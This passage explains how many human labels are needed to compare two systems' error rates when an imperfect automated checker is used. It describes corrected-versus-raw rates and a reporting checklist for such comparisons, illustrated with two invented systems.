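The number of labels needed depends on the difference in error rates the team wants to detect. If two systems have true error rates of 10% and 15%, and the checker has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, about 420 labels per system give an 80% chance of a significant result. Without the checker, the team would need about 680. For error rates of 10% and 12%, it would need about 2,400 labels per system with the checker and 3,800 without it. These numbers assume that claims are independent, so the real ones will usually be higher.

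If 2,400 labels are too many, the team can say that the two systems are within a few points of each other. It shouldn't go back to the checker's raw ranking to choose between them. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when the evidence is poor instead of picking the estimator with the most favourable result.

The published comparison should give the raw and corrected rates, the correction method, how many claims from each system people labelled, and how the team chose those claims. Fiedler's checklist also includes the TPR, TNR and J for each system, the difference in J, and confidence intervals, with a note of which sources of random variation they cover. For the two invented systems, the TPRs of 95% and 85% would explain why the raw ranking is wrong, and the interval from −1.5 to 5.7 points would show that the corrected ranking is still undecided.
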